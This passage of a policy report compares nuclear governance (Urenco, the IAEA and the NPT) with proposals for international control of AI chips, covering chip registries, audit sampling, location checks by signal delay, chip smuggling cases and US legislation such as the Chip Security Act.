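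Britain, the Netherlands and Germany jointly oversee Urenco, one of the world's largest suppliers of enriched uranium. The British and Dutch states each own a third of the company, and two German utilities own the rest. Although the German state owns no shares, it has as much say on sensitive questions as the other two, because their treaty set up a Joint Committee of the three governments that must decide unanimously. The committee supervises matters such as safeguards, secrecy and technology transfer, and leaves commercial management to the company. Governments that want a say in chipmaking could copy this arrangement without buying shares in a company such as TSMC, provided that the fab's home government agreed to a treaty.

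Unanimity also gave a national parliament some influence. In 1978 Dutch members of parliament demanded stricter safeguards before Urenco supplied fuel to Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They delayed the contract but did not stop it. The partners could threaten to supply Brazil from plants outside the Netherlands, which weakened the Dutch veto.

Urenco's worst failure was the theft of its centrifuge designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor in 1972. His employer had him translate secret German documents on an advanced centrifuge, and he spent time at the Almelo plant although his clearance did not cover such work. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with designs and a list of firms that made the parts. Pakistan used them to build an enrichment plant and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge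 technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court threw out the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

Joint ownership probably made the theft easier, since German designs had to circulate in the Netherlands and be translated. But a careless subcontractor could also have employed Khan in a purely national programme. The list of suppliers was perhaps as valuable as the drawings, because European companies then sold Pakistan many of the components. Stolen plans for an EUV machine would be less useful, since far fewer companies can make its optics and light source, and much of the skill needed to run a fab is in the heads of its engineers.

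Urenco later became more careful about sharing its technology. The centrifuges at its plant in New Mexico arrive as "black boxes". American staff may operate them, but the European governments keep control of the technology. A jointly supervised chip company could treat its lithography machines the same way, and give member states a vote on customers without giving them the designs.

### National plants under international inspection

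Most nuclear plants belong to a single state or its companies, and international inspectors check them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure that its help did not serve military purposes. Its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, gave the agency a much larger role. The treaty let the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them. The others promised not to acquire any, and in return received a right to civilian nuclear technology and a vague promise of disarmament.

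Article III contains the enforcement provisions. States without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. No party may supply them with such material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, unless the material comes under safeguards. The model agreement that inspectors still use dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency's founding.

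Safeguards resemble an audit. The operator declares how much material it has, and inspectors take measurements, put seals on containers and install cameras. At the end of each period they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

MUF = (B + R − S) − E

Here B is the stock at the beginning, R is what the plant received or produced, S is what it shipped or lost, and E is what inspectors measure at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 250, it should have 550. If inspectors find 546, they have to decide whether the missing 4 kilograms are a measurement error or a theft. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, an error of 1 per cent would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. AI chips would be easier to audit in this respect, because they are separate objects that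 an inspector can count exactly.

The nuclear non-proliferation system has had serious failures. India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a large secret programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but signing it is voluntary. North Korea left the treaty in 2003. The agency cannot punish violations itself, but it can refer them to the UN Security Council, where the great powers may disagree.

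Belfield describes Article III as barring exports to states that the IAEA has not found compliant. The rule is narrower, because it applies only to the exported material and not to the buyer's whole nuclear programme. Suppliers had to tighten it outside the treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal association of exporting countries formed after India's nuclear test, did not make safeguards on a buyer's whole programme a general condition of sale until 1992. In 2008 it exempted India, at American urging. A chip agreement would also depend on exporters' willingness to refuse a large customer, even a friendly country.

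### How the Secure Chips Agreement would work

Belfield's proposal begins with national regulation. Companies planning to train a model with more than about 10²⁶ FLOP, five times his figure for GPT-4, would have to notify their government, assess the risks, protect the model against theft, report how they use their data centres and share the results of safety tests. Over time, regulators could require companies to get approval before training or releasing a model.

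An International AI Agency would then align these national rules. Like the IAEA, it would set standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of the technology. Belfield expects it to grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and to begin with remote checks before trying inspections.

Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would punish noncompliance by refusing to export large quantities of advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not certified as compliant. A country that lost its certification could regain access by fixing its rules. Small purchases and ordinary chips would be exempt. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take an active part. Belfield thinks they would join because none of them wants another country to become a "compute haven", whose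 lax rules would attract AI companies the way a tax haven attracts money.

He sets out four phases:

1. The United States and its allies give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owner in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chips in its custody, and random audits from fab to data centre look for any that have gone astray.
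3. New chips must have security features that make misuse harder.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries that do not take part in the international agency.

Belfield discusses several features for the third phase. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message, because the reply takes longer to arrive from farther away. He puts the extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but it would be tens of milliseconds, because light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Another feature would limit how fast chips can exchange data, so a buyer could use them individually but not link thousands for a large training run. A third would make a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed certificate. Under "multiparty control", the chips for a large training run would start only after several parties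 had approved it, giving each a veto.

Multiparty control comes closest to shared oversight, because a foreign government could hold one of the keys. But if American officials alone issued the certificate, they could shut down another country's data centres, and few governments would want to buy chips on those terms.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to on-chip controls is getting companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to adopt them, a bigger one than technical feasibility. It suggests subsidising the first of these chips in public services like national health systems. It also argues that manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to several national ones. That may be true once regulation is unavoidable, but chipmakers that don't yet face a mandate have little reason to ask for one.

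The first three phases would help the United States enforce its own export controls even if no agreement followed. Belfield regards this as an advantage, because governments can begin without committing to the rest. It is also a risk for anyone who wants international oversight. Washington could complete the registry, the audits and the chip features, then stop before the fourth phase, the only one that would oblige supplier governments to act on someone else's judgement. The United States would then have much stronger national control and no outside agency to answer to.

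The proposal also has less to build on than it did when Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind the American reporting rules in January 2025. The proposed agency does not exist, and if it did, it might have to decide whether the United States met its standards. Nobody could credibly threaten to withhold Nvidia's chips from Nvidia's home country. American allies could withhold TSMC's wafers or ASML's machines, but Taiwan in particular could hardly risk doing so.

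### Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check governments and leave companies to national regulators. The organization would certify a country, or "jurisdiction", if its laws met minimum standards and its regulators could enforce them.

Aviation is one proposed model for overseeing chip manufacturing. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground planes, but the US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from flying to the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO standards. China and the EU have similar rules. Oversight of shipping and efforts against money laundering work in much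 the same way. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also cites ICAO and its shipping counterpart in calling for coordinated management of compute and chips.

Certified countries would ban imports of products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Governments often fail to punish a violator because each hopes another will take on the burden. Under this rule, a government that did not enforce the bans would risk losing its own certification. The disadvantage is that if a large market left the scheme, others might follow.

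To qualify, a country might have to license AI companies, large training runs and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre operators would have to account for all the chips they bought from manufacturers. The international organisation could track chips itself, though Trager and colleagues treat this as optional.

Belfield calls the difference between the two proposals a matter of degree, but it affects who has access to companies' secrets. His agency would monitor companies and data centres, and might eventually send its own inspectors. Under certification, a national regulator would have access to a company's secrets, and the international body would mostly oversee the regulator. Trager and colleagues consider this important because states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. However, a government could protect a national champion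 by inspecting it leniently. Small states that could not afford a regulator could ask the international body to monitor companies for them.

Denying chips gives power to the few states that make them, whereas denying market access gives some to any country with many customers. India or Brazil could bar foreign AI products from its market without making any advanced chips. However, customs officers can recognise a foreign aircraft much more easily than they can tell which AI model a company used to write its software. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would need further development. Enforcement might therefore have to rely more on chip export controls than the aviation comparison suggests.

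| Arrangement | Owner of the plants | Who decides | Check on compliance | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946, failed) | International authority | The authority, with no veto over punishment | Any national plant counts as a violation | Owners of mines and plants, subject to compensation |
| Urenco (since 1970) | Two states and two German utilities | Three governments, unanimously | National rules and international inspectors | The owners |
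| NPT and IAEA | States and companies | IAEA board and supplier governments | Accounts, measurements, inspections | Member states, and suppliers that forgo sales |
| Secure Chips Agreement (proposal) | Private companies | International agency and chip suppliers | Registry, audits, chip features | Chipmakers and uncertified importers |
| Certification of jurisdictions (proposal) | Private companies | International organisation and importing countries | Audits of national regulators | AI companies in uncertified countries |

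International membership alone would not make either proposal democratic. The IAEA's outgoing board reserves ten seats on the next board for the countries it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues think a similar rule might persuade the leading AI states to join. They would balance it with seats for other states, technical experts and civil society. Such a board would give countries without chips a voice, but it would also guarantee votes to the countries with the most to lose from strict rules.

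### How far chips resemble enriched uranium

Belfield's analogy is strongest on the number of suppliers. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in chip production have one to three. He does not expect this concentration to disappear soon. But with so few suppliers, one dissenter can defeat the whole arrangement. The dispute over ASML's sales shows that allies can share a general aim and still disagree about particular machines.

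Chips age quickly, which makes the threat of cutting off supply more effective. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a country that breaks off relations with its suppliers can keep its stock indefinitely. A country with a warehouse of AI chips would fall behind within a few years. Belfield concludes that hoarding cannot replace continued access. This holds for competition at the frontier, but old chips can still be dangerous, because the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling while the plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes. Rapid ageing also makes delays more harmful. If the agency took 12 months to settle a dispute over certification, an innocent country could miss much of a generation of chips.

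Civilian demand for chips is far larger and more varied than demand for enriched uranium, which goes mainly to electricity companies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that demand for AI chips exceeds supply and that AI companies are raising prices, tightening limits on customers or training smaller models. Access is therefore a valuable reward for good behaviour. Chipmakers also lose less money from denial during a shortage, since another buyer will take the chips an uncertified country cannot have. In a glut, the same companies would lobby hard for exemptions. Denial would also harm hospitals, banks and universities that had no part in their government's decisions.

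Nuclear suppliers can reduce such harm by selling fuel that works in a power station but is too weakly enriched for a bomb. No comparable AI chip exists, because the same processor can train a translation program or a dangerous model. Chips with limited connections would be an attempt to create one, and Belfield suggests that suppliers could sell them to countries that are not allowed to have the full version. This would work less well if engineers found ways to train large models over slow links, and he acknowledges that advances in distributed training would weaken his whole case.

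Chips also lack a physical signature. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and inspectors can find traces of enrichment in surface swabs years later. A smuggled AI chip looks like any other electronic component and emits nothing while it is switched off. However, a working chip can report its identity and respond to queries, unlike nuclear material. Large data centres are also about as visible as nuclear plants, and Belfield gives the example of a 960-megawatt Amazon campus beside one. Chips are harder to detect between the fab and the data centre, because they travel in small boxes.

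The greatest difference from the nuclear case is probably that a thief can copy a trained AI model in full, while nobody can copy enriched uranium. Critics object that AI is intangible, and Belfield replies that training it requires hardware. But a rule on chip exports can do little once a model has leaked, whereas nuclear safeguards can still track material after enrichment.

Other critics say that an international agency needs more agreement on the danger than now exists, or that the IAEA has failed. Belfield hopes that tests of new models will produce evidence on which governments can agree. In the IAEA's defence, he points out that 178 countries belong to it, equal to 92 per cent of UN membership, and says that most assessments consider it successful. The size of its membership is weak evidence of success, since Iraq was a member when it ran its secret nuclear programme. A better argument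 is that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected in the 1960s, although alliances and American pressure also helped to limit their spread.

### Unequal access, smuggling and China

Belfield concedes that the Agreement might seem as unfair as the NPT, which permanently divided states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. He expects resentment from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips but might not have adequate regulation. The Agreement would be more open than the NPT in one way, because any state could qualify by adopting the rules, and the agency would have a duty to share benefits. But a certificate would only give a state the right to buy chips, and the supplier countries would still own the factories and set the price.

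CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* criticises President Biden's chip export rule, which sorted countries into tiers, for assuming that most second-tier countries had never been serious contenders in AI. Even a country that was unlikely to succeed may object to being barred from trying. This objection is weaker against Belfield's plan, where a country's own conduct would decide its status. It would apply fully if certification followed alliances in practice, as the exemption for India suggests it might.

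A second problem is that denying countries chips gives them an incentive to evade the controls. They could smuggle chips, develop algorithms that need fewer of them or build their own supply chains. Belfield replies that existing export controls already create these incentives, and that most assessments find relatively little smuggling. The second point now looks weaker, as Grunewald, in *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception*, considers smuggling widespread and wants the United States to make stopping it a priority. The first point is sounder, because a registry would at least make diversion easier to trace than it is now. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends adding limits on training compute and on cloud access to models, since evading several controls at once is harder. It also warns that if each country builds these controls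 alone, evaders will exploit the gaps between jurisdictions, which supports having some kind of agreement.

China would probably see the plan as another attempt to hold it back. Belfield thinks this would be partly unfair, because the controls he describes cut China off altogether, while his agreement would let it regain access by accepting verified safeguards. But Washington has agreed to let some Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 in return for a share of the proceeds, so Beijing would compare Belfield's conditions with a simple payment.

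A deeper difficulty with the offer is that China might regain access to chips only by submitting to an agency in which it had no vote. Belfield considers an agency of American allies more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over export controls and American fear of espionage. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused a better offer that would have made it a member. A Chinese government that doubted the agency's fairness could reasonably prefer to invest in its own fabs, even if success was many years away.

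### How international should chip distribution be?

Some specialists in international AI governance doubt that chip distribution needs a broad international regime. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) compared nine policy areas by whether problems spill across borders, whether companies can escape to countries with weaker rules, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to work together. They found that the benefits of internationalising chip distribution were "lower or mixed". A summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner institutes, recommends that governments handle such areas nationally or with less international involvement.

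Trager and two of his co-authors on the certification proposal, Anka Reuel and Lennart Heim, also worked on the comparison. The two positions are compatible because the certification proposal covers AI regulation in general and uses chip exports as an additional means of enforcement. A small number of supplier states can restrict chips effectively, so adding a hundred more members might contribute little.

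Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits in international oversight of compute providers, the companies that rent out computing capacity. A customer refused by a provider in one country can use one in another without moving any hardware, so gaps between national rules matter more for these providers. On this evidence, Belfield's international agency has a stronger case than his export agreement, and the agreement would need only the main suppliers as members. But the comparison's four questions cover how well governance works and leave out whether countries that depend on imported chips should have a say in who receives them.

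## Registering and inspecting AI chips from the factory onward

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, like most plans for international control of compute, depends on a registry of AI chips, their owners and their locations. No global registry exists today. Without one, an international agency could not tell whether a country had 50,000 AI chips or 500,000, or whether its government was keeping its promises.

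Scher and Thiergart consider it more reliable for the agency to follow the chips than to search for large data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to house AI chips, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen plants for all processes finer than 14 nanometres, as of 2023, and describes a registry as feasible in the near term.

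### From wafer to finished chip

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that chipmakers register their plants, report how many AI chips they make and who buys them, and log every batch of wafers in a digital ledger that would reveal later changes. Suppliers would declare their sales of the main equipment and materials, such as EUV machines, packaging equipment and photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern. Inspectors, sometimes arriving unannounced, would compare the chipmakers' reports with production logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies.

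The ledger can show that nobody altered an entry, but not that the entry was true in the first place. Comparing entries with the records of suppliers and customers is more useful, because a fab that wanted to hide chips would need those companies to make matching false entries.

Even an honest count of wafers leaves a surprising amount of doubt about the number of chips. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, and Nvidia's H100 processor has an area of 814 square millimetres. Engineers estimate the number of complete chips on a wafer with this formula:

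N ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of one chip, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For the H100, this gives about 87 − 23, or roughly 63 chips per wafer without rounding the two terms first.

If each wafer holds 63 candidate chips, a fab that processes 10,000 wafers makes 630,000 candidates, many of them defective. If the fab reports a yield of 80 per cent, it declares 504,000 working chips. If the true yield is 81 per cent, another 6,300 working chips could leave the plant unrecorded. Inspectors could not easily detect a discrepancy of one percentage point, because yields differ between products and rise as engineers gain experience.

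Inspectors should count finished units after packaging, because by then the manufacturer has tested the processors, and because few plants do advanced packaging. They could check that the number of processors a packaging plant received equals the total in finished units, in stock and scrapped. They would need to watch the scrap being destroyed, or a dishonest plant could declare good chips defective and keep them. Memory provides a second check. Each Nvidia B300 contains eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a plant that hid 1,000 B300s would also have to account for 8,000 stacks bought from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

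The registry must be able to identify each finished chip. Manufacturers already give AI chips serial numbers, but someone can move a label from one chip to another. A more secure method uses a secret cryptographic key stored inside the chip. An inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the key, and the registry confirms that the signature belongs to that chip. Researchers have also proposed identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for checking chips through mobile phone networks, notes that these methods identify a chip but don't show where it is.

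Chips are hardest to follow after the first sale. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server makers or through distributors, who usually sell to many scattered, smaller resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that under American law Nvidia is generally not liable for a reseller's actions unless it knows that the reseller plans to divert the chips. Investigators can trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records, but forged papers can deceive them, so Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low. A registry would improve on these checks if it counted a sale as complete only after both buyer and seller had reported it.

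### Who would keep the register

One proposal would have an independent international non-profit keep a register of AI chips. Manufacturers would send it each chip's identifier, and buyers and sellers would both confirm every transfer, perhaps within seven days. Without the buyer's confirmation, a seller could claim to have transferred chips that it still held. The non-profit would also record rentals and the destruction of old chips, but it could remove chips that low-risk customers bought in small quantities. The register's data would be public by default.

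To encourage honest reporting, the makers of each new chip could pay a refundable deposit of 5 per cent of its price, which later owners would claim in five yearly instalments. If an instalment went unclaimed, the body would know that the chip might have gone missing. The deposit on a $40,000 chip would be $2,000, or $200 million for a cluster of 100,000 chips. Amazon could afford to have that much money tied up, but a new cloud company might struggle to.

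Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global compute supply registry focused on production. An international technical body would run it and share the data with regulators. National governments would punish false reports with fines, export bans or a refusal to supply machines and materials. A separate chain-of-custody database would track each chip's owner, declared use and location after its sale.

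The non-profit could start sooner because a deposit scheme would need only the cooperation of a few chip designers. The supply registry needs governments to pass laws and agree on common definitions. But the non-profit has no legal right to enter a fab, so although it could discover that a registered chip was missing, it would have little chance of finding one that the manufacturer had never registered. A workable system would probably need both the supply registry's factory inspections and the non-profit's rule that buyers and sellers each report transfers.

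The two bodies would also be accountable to different people. Anyone could check a public register, including journalists and governments of countries without fabs, but the non-profit would answer to its board and funders, not to voters. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that technical agencies, trade bodies, and the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could define which chips to register. This would let the supplying countries control the registry's scope, while countries that only buy chips would have to report under rules they had not helped to write. Full publication could help thieves track shipments or show a hostile state which buildings to attack. A compromise would be to publish totals by country and owner, and give exact locations only to inspectors.

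### Checking a sample of the chips

Inspectors could not examine every AI chip in the world, but random samples can reveal a great deal. Suppose that 1 per cent of registered chips are missing from their declared locations. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is present is 0.99, and the chance that 300 such chips are all present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore:

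1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The size of the registry hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for 2 million chips as for 100,000. The share of missing chips matters much more. If only 0.1 per cent are missing, inspectors who check 300 chips have a 26 per cent chance of finding a gap, and they need about 3,000 checks to raise that chance to 95 per cent. In a registry of 20 million chips, 0.1 per cent is still 20,000 chips, enough for a substantial cluster.

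Sampling also cannot find chips that nobody registered. In the earlier example, inspectors could check registered chips for years without discovering the 6,300 that the fab had hidden by reporting a false yield. A single missing chip may only mean that a clerk typed the wrong serial number, so the registry's rules would have to specify what happens after a failed check.

Inspectors also have to check that the chips they see work. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that, according to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm assistant during an inspection. Inspectors who only counted boxes and read labels could have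 approved the site. Avellar and Grunewald recommend verifying the identity of company representatives, testing that equipment works, and using the cryptographic key to confirm the identity of a running chip.

Video inspections are cheaper than physical ones, but AI can now generate a convincing false camera feed in real time. Inspectors could reduce this risk by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular server or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspections as moderately effective and physical inspections as highly effective.

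They give the same high rating to random return requests, which nobody yet uses for export controls. The owner would receive a chip's serial number and have 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Data centres already replace faulty chips, and one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year, so a few extra removals would be a small burden. An international body would need its own offices, because a Chinese company would be unlikely to agree to send its chips to an American embassy. Staff everywhere would need secure storage and training to recognise replicas.

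### Checking location by signal delay

Inspectors can also use the signal delay that Belfield describes to check roughly where a chip is. The chip signs its reply to a server at a known location, and each millisecond of the round trip through optical fibre means at most 100 kilometres between the chip and the server. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Radio signals travel about 1.5 times as fast, so a cautious inspector would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres. This still rules out southern China, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, but does not show which building the chip is in.

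A slow reply gives inspectors a reason to visit, but it does not prove that a chip has moved, because heavy network traffic can also cause delays. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. That would be a trivial expense for Nvidia. Engineers have already built a basic version of the software for the H100.

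Chips cannot respond to delay checks while they are in a warehouse or on a ship, so thieves could take them before the checks begin. A skilled attacker could also interfere with the network, take over one of the servers or extract a chip's secret key and use it elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys against the best-equipped states, and in 2024 they expected more secure chips to take at least two years to develop. Delay checks are therefore more useful at present for catching commercial smugglers than for enforcing an agreement between the United States and China.

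### Finding chips that nobody declared

Inspections and location checks work only for chips that are in the registry. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three sub-problems: preventing monitored chips from escaping control, bringing all new chips under control, and detecting hidden capacity that already exists. The eight proposals they compared focus most on preventing escape. Seven include stationing inspectors at data centres, for example. Six include using satellites to look for hidden data centres, and the other two include no method for detecting them.

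One of those two is the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap helped to write. The comparison slightly understates this proposal by leaving out its registry of chip locations and its fab inspections. With these added, all eight proposals include a location registry and four include fab inspections.

Hidden capacity is the sub-problem that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to become unmanageable first as dangerous models need less compute. Inspectors monitor known chips one by one, so a lower limit makes their work more expensive but not impossible, and in an emergency they could have the power cut off. New chips come from a few large factories. Hidden data centres, by contrast, become harder to distinguish from other buildings as they shrink:

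| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | Cooling | How easy to recognise from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly detectable by satellite |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Difficult |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Nearly impossible, because it fits in a 12-metre container |

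Using electricity records would also lead officials to investigate many innocent customers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency miners, smelters and paper mills, like data centres, draw power steadily day and night.

The 10,000 figure is less certain than it may look in the table. It is based on one researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four below. Intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites. But the figure applies only if the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if deliberately concealed. That is far above the 16 H100s at which one draft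 treaty would begin monitoring.

The amount of compute already outside public view is considerable. According to the Epoch AI figures they use, researchers have located the sites of only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million. Of these, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. (Koopmanschap and Barten refer to chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is probably different.)

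Governments may be able to find most of those 4.5 million chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, whereas governments could demand sales records from Nvidia and its distributors. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. These could form 100 clusters of 10,000, each small enough to be hard to find if its owner took precautions.

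Once inspectors registered every new chip at the factory, the number of hidden chips would stop growing and soon be a small share of the total. But as algorithms improved, the owners of those hidden chips could do more with them. Every year without a registry adds millions of chips that inspectors would later have to find, so governments that expect to want an agreement have good reason to start recording production before they negotiate one.

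Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement, and what should happen after a violation. Whistleblowers might help detect violations, because even a small hidden data centre needs builders, technicians and electricity. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal exports between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then went to the House. An international agency could offer similar rewards, but it would also have to protect informants from their own governments.

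### Smuggling under the present system

The United States has no comparable registry, and its officials often lose track of chips soon after export. A smuggler typically starts with a legal shipment to an approved buyer, then resells the chips until some reach a prohibited customer. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Setting up a shell company takes a few days and costs a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and put it on the trade blacklist.

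Prosecutors have become more active. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged a group with smuggling chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. The Super Micro case in March 2026 allegedly involved chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. These cases show that smuggling can be a large business, but they don't show what share of all exports smugglers divert, because investigators know only about the shipments they have found.

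The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, also raises questions about the enforcers. Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months on suspicion of smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies from Southeast Asia. President Trump had earlier ordered action, for the third time that year, against companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia's chips, and Business Today reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick opposed it.

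Nobody has shown that Nvidia improperly influenced the investigation. But the same department both promotes and polices American exports, and it may hesitate to act against a customer of the country's most important chip company. International inspectors would not have this conflict of interest, but they could not arrest a smuggler or seize a shipment, so they would depend on the same national authorities to act on their findings.

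### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking tool

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which, according to Eastland, would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Members introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Like the MATCH Act, it is due to go into the annual defence bill but was not yet law on 5 December.

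The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of the Chip Security Act did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, and it let the Commerce Department waive some rules that might harm American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the department could choose "periodic" audits, which a company might anticipate, instead of random ones. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. If officials chose scheduled audits, the law would add little to the kind of inspection that the Super Micro defendants allegedly fooled. Commerce would also have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

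The industry has been inconsistent about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

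Nvidia's actions since then support Foster's account. On 30 November 2026, three days before chief executive Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software reports each chip's identity and condition to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and estimates the chip's location partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

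Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a very small part of the world's stock. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that Nvidia had announced no penalties for customers who refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has also set no timetable for the requirement. Under this arrangement, an American company monitors its own customers, with American officials as auditors. Singapore and Malaysia would get no right to see data about chips on their own territory.

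A chip's location does not show who is using it. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap, and Nvidia said it would apply the rule worldwide. A registry for an international agreement would also have to record who rents large amounts of compute, as the non-profit proposal suggests.

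### Trade secrets, costs and remote control

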